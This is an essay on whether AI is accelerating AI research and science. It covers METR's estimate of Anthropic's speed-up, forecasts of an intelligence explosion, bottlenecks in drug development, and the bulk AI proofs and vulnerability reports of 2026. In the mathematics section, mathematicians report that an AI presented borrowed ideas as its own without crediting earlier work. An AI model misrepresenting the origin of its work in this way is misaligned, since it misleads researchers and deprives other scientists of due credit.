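People's estimates of how much more they get done with AI can also be wrong. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown that developers overestimate such gains. In a 2025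 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

The 2025 result is weak evidence about current models, and METR has had trouble repeating the trial. Some programmers now expect so much from AI that they avoid studies in which they might have to work without it, or withhold the tasks where it would help most. METR (2026) therefore considers its follow-up study's estimate a likely lower bound. Self-reports probably exaggerate the gain, and trials may now understate it. METR (2026) also said that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report offered little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

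Doing tasks faster is also different from producing more value, and METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey published in May. One of Anthropic's examples shows the difference. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened without AI, so the company did not save four years of research time.

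Even when AI increases the output of useful code, slower steps limit how much this speeds up research. Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company now has Claude check every proposed change as well. This should save people time, but when Anthropic tested the reviewer on past work, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but the company's compute had also grown significantly, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

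Estimates differ widely on how much more productive researchers would have to become for overall progress to double, given the limits on compute described earlier. METR's July note offers a guess of about 3.5 times, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around 5 times. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would mean about 40 times if the observed gain was fourfold. If the METR guess is right, a true fourfold gain would already have doubled the pace of progress, but if Anthropic's estimate is right, it would have had only a small effect.

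### Is AI itself improving faster?

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3.

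The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Measure | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
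| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that figure is a guess, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This does not answer Tadepalli's objection, which is about the compute that researchers use for experiments. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

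Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Readers could easily have imagined a figure much smaller than the central estimate in a confidential version, which was only slightly under 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower, but considered one above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

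Progress can also speed up without AI doing any of the research, when people find a better method. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But reasoning models had been available for about a year by October 2025, so METR's earlier period already includes part of their effect. Their arrival alone therefore does not easily explain a further doubling.

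Google DeepMind's internal index of model capability, by contrast, had risen at a steady rate up to October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google released four versions in about five weeks and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement ran on its own.

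The two accounts may not contradict each other. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI's contribution, while the October report measured the total rate of progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, a growing contribution from AI might be just enough to keep progress on its old trend. Releasing four versions of one model family in quick succession also does not mean the underlying technology improved faster. On the pace of progress, the October report deserves more weight because it used a consistent measure over time, though the company's work had advanced by the time of the interview.

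### How close is self-sustaining acceleration?

Chan and colleagues, citing the July 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, write that productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. They add that the gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

To reach this threshold, the pace of progress has to keep rising while staff and chips stay fixed, so doubling it once is not enough. In the growth equation behind r, progress speeds up only if each doubling of software quality raises research effort by more than a factor of 2^(1/r). That is an increase of more than 44% if r is 1.9 and more than 78% if r is 1.2. If r is 0.5, effort has to more than quadruple. Before full automation, better software speeds up only part of the work, so research effort may not rise enough even if r is above 1.

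Anthropic's own safety policy uses a different threshold, which is met when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research plausibly explains the increase. In the documents for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of its assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

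Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though this result depends mostly on whether it does compound. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought says the assessment gave him strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only moderate reason to think that an explosion would follow.

He argues that modest gains in model capability had recently added a lot of useful research labour, more than he expected. That labour had roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But a shortage could still appear later, and the best new methods might depend on ever larger training runs. Some of the recent progress also came because new techniques, such as reinforcement learning, made improvements easier to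 find. This slightly favours an explosion if such techniques keep appearing.

### When would the automation be complete?

Published forecasts range from about two years to more than two decades, but they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI fully trains its own successor | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
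| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Polled April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

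Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that by the end of 2028 people would probably be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so. Axios pointed out that Anthropic has built its brand on warnings of this kind. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but still envisages people supervising it. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

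Patel used to expect superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he explained that he had changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics does show that AI can go from helping experts to producing major results very quickly, but computers can check the answers in that field.

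Erdil gave his estimates in a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. His median is much later than Patel's date, but he gives an explosion a 20% chance within about two years. That is too high for a government to ignore, even if it accepts 2040 as the most reasonable date to plan around. Erdil's 20% and Clark's 60% could both be right if an AI that builds its successor had a one-in-three chance of setting off such an explosion almost at once.

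The panel's dates look the most cautious, partly because they concern a much harder test. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about every mainly non-physical occupation, and its medians assume the milestone will arrive this century. AI could take over AI research years before it outperformed strong professionals in law, teaching and management. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Patel's change of mind suggests that some members might now give earlier dates.

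## Whether more capable AI would mean faster science and technology

Even if AI takes over AI research and improves much faster as a result, medicine, energy and manufacturing may not keep pace. A system could become very good at making training code more efficient without learning anything new about the liver, and somebody would still have to test any new idea it had about the liver. Science could also speed up without an intelligence explosion, if ordinary growth in computing power kept increasing the number of artificial researchers.

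### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate that pace, they compress the years since 1925 into ten years, so that the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

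One argument that more capable AI would speed up science and technology compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort is the thinking that all AI systems contribute to research, measured by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much. In early 2025, a model of given ability was becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would support a 25-fold increase in AI research effort each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

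Such growth makes little difference while AI contributes only a sliver of the world's research. It starts to matter at parity, the point where AI adds as much as a doubling of the human research workforce would. A year after parity, at the same growth rate, AI would contribute as much as 25 such workforces. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one. They give two scenarios for the ten years after it:

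| Growth over ten years | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | None | 1,000 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
| Compute for running models | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| AI research effort | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

The conservative scenario has no software feedback loop, so the argument doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own improvement. More chips and steadily better algorithms are enough to raise AI research effort fivefold a year. But the scenario is conservative only by comparison, because it still requires efficiency to improve 10,000-fold while training runs stay the same size, even though some of the best past methods paid off only in larger runs.

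MacAskill and Moorhouse then allow for diminishing returns, using the same kind of equation as the one behind r, with values for the whole economy: λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4. The ratio is about 0.3, so technology as a whole would not keep accelerating by itself. It would need a continuing supply of extra researchers, which AI would provide. The calculation has two steps:

- To make progress ten times as fast, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
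- To stay at that pace for ten years as ideas get harder to find, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by a further 29.

Effort therefore has to grow about 620-fold. The conservative scenario supplies ten million-fold, which in this model brings more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to work in them. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a 70% weight in research effort, about the same as labour's share of research spending, and hold everything else fixed. On those figures the requirement rises to about 7,000-fold, and they assume 10,000-fold to be safe. The conservative scenario still exceeds that a thousand times over. (Their text at one point gives the scenario's growth as ten billion-fold, but their table and calculations use ten million.)

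### If progress has to wait for experiments

The calculation is weakest in its treatment of experiments. It assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If that is wrong, the scenario's thousandfold surplus of artificial researchers adds almost nothing.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse thank Trammell and try a different formula. In this formula, researchers first do the work that is easy to divide, then mostly wait for experiments that have to happen in order. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

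Even that result is generous, because progress reaches the 13-fold pace only at the end of the decade. If the workforce grows steadily over the ten years, progress averages about seven times the old pace, for a total of 70 years' worth. The formula also ignores the fact that ideas get harder to find, and including the paper's own estimate of this effect cuts the 70 years to roughly 40. The aggressive scenario, with ten million times as much effort again, reaches only about 50. Forty years of progress in ten would still be extraordinary. But if this formula is closer to the truth, the number of artificial researchers matters much less than how quickly the world can run experiments.

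MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments. These methods would help, though nobody knows how much. The two also argue that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. This last reply fits poorly with their own model, which takes its values from productivity in the whole economy, because a theorem raises productivity only when somebody uses it.

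### Robots that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technology to lead to an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots extract materials and build factories, power plants and more robots. Today, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If robots could do that work, industry could keep doubling until it ran short of natural resources.

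In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years. If three quarters of them do this while the rest make other goods, the total doubles about every two and a half years. They also estimate that a $100,000 robot could work five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year, and would pay for itself in under six months. Both examples depend on robots that can replace skilled workers, and building those is the hard part. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first robots.

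An industrial explosion would eventually supply the laboratories and equipment that faster research needs, but probably too late to help in the first years after parity, when artificial researchers would already be waiting for experiments.

### Invention, application and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, no matter how fast AI methods improve. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

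They divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application, which they call innovation, turns the methods into products, such as an AI code editor. In diffusion, people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. An intelligence explosion would directly speed up only the first stage, and each of the others has its own speed limits.

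Electricity shows how slowly a new technology can spread through an economy. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, the gains had not appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

Safety requirements can slow the progress of AI that has to learn in the real world. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through a loop, in which better technology lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people, from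 drug testing to economic policy, and they don't think societies should allow such experiments to multiply quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse partly because they measure economic change rather than invention. A laboratory that discovers a hundred useful materials in a year has made rapid progress in invention, even if builders take thirty years to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that such discoveries would come quickly and still be right that the economy would change slowly.

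Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for technologies that matter before many people use them. A new weapon, for example, can matter once a single government or group builds it. They hold that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, but they leave military AI out of their analysis. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically fair, but it gives no reason to expect AI to spread quickly in hospitals or factories.

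The slow adoption of electricity may also be a poor guide to how AI will spread in science, where researchers have taken it up quickly. In an Anthropic survey of quantitative social scientists, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

### Where the work piles up

Quick adoption has not yet led to a clear rise in finished research. In March 2026 Anthropic began a randomised trial with social scientists who had not yet used coding agents, and gave 400 of them access to its agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months this group had started 14% more projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Social science papers take a long time to finish, so the extra projects may still produce some.

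In the same study, researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more than those who hadn't. But they may have been more productive to begin with, so this weaker evidence could overstate how much the agents helped.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, across a much wider range of fields. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

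Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* also reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments, over the past two years. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced. Google, which sells AI, led the study. It recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have reached too many frequent users of AI. The time savings are also the scientists' own estimates, and programmers have been badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

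A growing backlog doesn't mean that science has slowed down. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year gains nothing from having 200 to choose from instead of 20, unless it gets better at choosing. If AI raises the share of tested ideas that work from one in ten to three in ten, the laboratory makes three times as many discoveries with the same equipment. The survey doesn't measure whether this is happening, but it reports a shift towards safer questions, which might raise the success rate while making each success less important.

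Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *Could AI slow science?* that science as a whole may not benefit from AI even if individual scientists do. In *AI as Normal Technology* they cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to gain attention in fields that publish more papers. That pattern comes from papers written by people, and AI might help readers find the good ideas in a large literature. The survey gives their worry some support but does not show that AI is slowing science down.

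How much a field can speed up depends heavily on how hard it is to check results. A computer can check a mathematical proof almost for free, but biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer, as Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate how AI's effect on research differs between fields. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, AI's current abilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. Automating every step that isn't physical could raise it as much as 15- or 16-fold. The gains are smaller in biology and chemistry because of laboratory work. Anthropic offers these figures as scenarios rather than forecasts.

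In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system did. Finding out requires laboratory work, which can take far longer than the search.

It is also unclear how much of the discovery was the agents' own work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations.

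In November OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with help from specialised models in supplying sequences and choosing candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News. That rate is useful when a laboratory can test many designs at once, since a batch of 200 would yield about 22 that bind. It would be much less useful if each test took years, as tests in people often do.

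### A new drug, from design to patient

A hypothetical drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, shows how these limits combine. The stage lengths in the table are invented, on the assumption that AI makes the first two stages about eight times faster and most of the others slightly faster.

| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI | What it still waits for |
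|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an idea | 12 | 1 | Very little |
| Designing a molecule | 12 | 2 | Laboratory tests of the designs |
| Tests on cells and animals | 24 | 18 | Living tissue and animals |
| Trials in people | 72 | 60 | Patients' bodies |
| Regulatory review | 12 | 9 | Officials, meetings and notice periods |
| Production and first use | 12 | 12 | Factories, doctors and insurers |
| Total | 144 | 102 | |

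AI has already shortened the first stage. Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for this disease. According to *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, it did in hours the reading and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. The protein designs suggest that AI can shorten the second stage too.

After that, the gains are smaller. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate. In human trials, AI can search medical records for suitable patients, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests this could ease the recruitment bottleneck. But a trial that has to show patients keep their sight for two years must still follow the last patient for two years after they join.

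Regulators also add delays. In the United States, a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A government can change a notice period, unlike the time an eye disease takes to progress.

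In this example, the whole process falls from 12 years to eight and a half. Making the first two stages instantaneous would save only another three months. A society that wants new drugs sooner would gain more by working on the later stages, for example by finding early measurements that reliably predict whether a treatment will work.

AI could also increase the number of new drugs without making any one of them arrive much sooner. But testing ten times as many candidates would require roughly ten times as many trial patients, along with more doctors, animal laboratories and reviewers. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, and asked how to widen them before the candidates arrive.

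Better drug candidates would produce more new drugs from the same number of clinical trials. If 100 drugs can be tested in people and ten succeed, raising the success rate to 30% would triple the number of new drugs. To find such candidates, AI would have to predict what a drug does in a human body. This is much harder than designing a protein that binds its target, because a protein can bind perfectly and still be toxic or do nothing for the patient.

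## How mathematics and computer security coped with AI findings in bulk

Mathematics and computer security need no animal tests or clinical trials, but in 2026 people in both fields received findings from AI faster than they could deal with them. Mathematicians received hundreds of proofs, while security teams received reports of tens of thousands of possible software flaws and then, in December, news of weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption. These are small, partial examples of what a wider intelligence explosion might do to many fields at once.

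### The results of autumn 2026

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. On 6 October the company published 722 papers at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded about once in eleven attempts. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

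Larger results followed over the next two months:

- On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.
- The same announcement included a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem.
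- On 20 November, Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of computer code, writes Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.
- On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that Anthropic's version gives the stronger bound.
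- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, as the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported. It describes a linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space that maps no smaller closed part of the space into itself, apart from the trivial cases.
- On 4 December, OpenAI's papers constructed "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but never smoothly (covered by GeekRadar in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

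### What the computer checks

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Without Lean, nobody could have confirmed the Riemann proof quickly, because reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take a person almost seven months.

Most of the checking took less than a day with Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results from the day of the announcement. All 175,187 parts of the proof compiled without errors, and two independently written checking programs accepted the whole proof. A couple of further checks were still running that evening. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped check an Anthropic proof, but the results came from the checking programs rather than from Claude's assessment of the argument.

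These programs confirm that a proof establishes the theorem written in the code, but people still have to check that this is the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean using its "natural numbers", but those include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code would be false.

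People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every automatic check.

Comparing statements can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. To be sure what it proves, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked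 in Lean" might assume it covered the main claim.

More than half of the 722 papers came with no Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three of those because of a sign error.

### A committee for one proof

OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for the October results. They would organise groups to study the work and advise on how to release it. Five physicists and mathematicians took on the Yang–Mills proof. A week after the announcement, Douglas and colleagues were still checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

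On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Lean cannot catch a theorem that is too weak for the claim it is meant to test. Finding that mistake in this one result took five leading experts up to a month.

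The committee had withheld the proof while it worked, and many people objected. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because it lets the committee publish a result with an explanation of what the result establishes. But they concluded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and that the physics community had not yet discussed the matter. They therefore released everything else they had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed, and said they would not delay later material.

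Each choice had a drawback. During the delay, only a small group could look for mistakes or build on the proof. After the release, other physicists were left to find the mistakes in a pile of unassessed work.

### Understanding and credit

OpenAI calls the October manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into scientific understanding. The mathematicians advising the company described its earlier mass release as "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

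The day after that release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help. She had to ask an OpenAI model to piece together two of the paper's basic claims from passages scattered across the text. She also thought people could learn a lot from the paper.

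Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He expects practical uses to come once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere. This is one of his reasons for keeping human understanding at the centre of the field. He admits that someone could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Applications would then no longer have to wait for human understanding, but people would have little basis for judging which ones were worth pursuing.

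To speed up human review, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed $15 million in funding and resources for mathematicians who evaluate AI results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Divided among the 719 papers left in OpenAI's October release, that would be about $21,000 each, enough to pay for a fair amount of reading. Finding qualified readers may be harder, because probably only a handful of people in the world know the background to some of these problems.

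Credit was already a problem before the mass release. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician said that AI tended to present every idea as its own. She and her colleagues had recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the AI had not credited. She said this would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew of the earlier results. In September, mathematicians accused OpenAI of trying to upstage them on another very hard problem (Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*). The Yang–Mills committee likewise found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

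Mathematicians normally rely on reputation to keep authors honest about crediting earlier work, but a model has no career at risk. The company that publishes the papers has a reputation to protect, and OpenAI has promised better citations in future. Even so, someone who knows the literature has to notice missing citations, which takes time from the same few experts who are needed to check and explain the proofs.

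### What to work on now

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but he calls this objection untenable. He argues that anyone may try to solve an open problem, and that the objectors had not explained why the public would be better off if AI companies refrained. No one could enforce such a rule once ordinary subscribers had similar tools. Other researchers objected that OpenAI had kept the model to itself. This is a stronger complaint, because mathematicians who cannot use the model cannot ask it to explain an obscure step.

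In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman of Princeton argues that mathematicians should decide what they want to happen to mathematics, because asking what will happen to it turns them into spectators. In Aaronson's summary, people would still decide which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. OpenAI's October results fit this view, since the company gave its model a list of problems to solve. But nothing shows that AI could not learn to choose good problems too.

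The choice is hardest for students. A doctoral student who picked a well-known open problem in 2025 could easily see an AI system solve it before the thesis was finished. Explaining AI proofs, connecting them to other fields or posing new questions may be safer, but universities and journals have traditionally given the most credit for proving theorems. Moshkovitz imagined a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out. That future may suit established researchers better than beginners, who have usually developed such ideas by working through proofs themselves. Institutions have only begun to respond. Theoretical computer scientists, for example, are surveying their community about how FOCS, one of the field's two main conferences, should change.

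### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. The model found ten thousand serious flaws within weeks.

After a software flaw is found, somebody has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers have to write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else and release it, and users then have to install it. Before AI, finding flaws took so much skilled work that the later steps could more or less keep up.

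Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the ledger since it appeared. The figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Status of findings | Early September | Early November |
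|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to its ledger and recorded 15 more fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, and VulnCheck both stress this gap. It doesn't measure what share of known flaws maintainers fixed, because in September the ledger marked only 2,096 findings as reported to a maintainer. Much of the backlog had built up before reaching maintainers, while findings waited for someone to confirm and report them.

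The ledger also leaves out a large part of the project. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly fix flaws in their own products, and outsiders cannot count those fixes. The public numbers are most informative about open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work.

Volunteers also have to deal with mistaken reports. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. That is a small sample from one project, and maintainers may accept that something is a bug without considering it a security problem, but they still had to spend time on every report.

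The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns official numbers to security flaws in many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October so its volunteers could rest. No emergency came up. September was still a record month, with 34 numbered flaws published in a little over two weeks (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*).

AI may also be able to help with the later steps. In November, OpenAI described an automated system that had found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and had written a patch for each. Maintainers have less to do when they receive a tested patch rather than only a warning, but they still have to decide whether to trust the patch.

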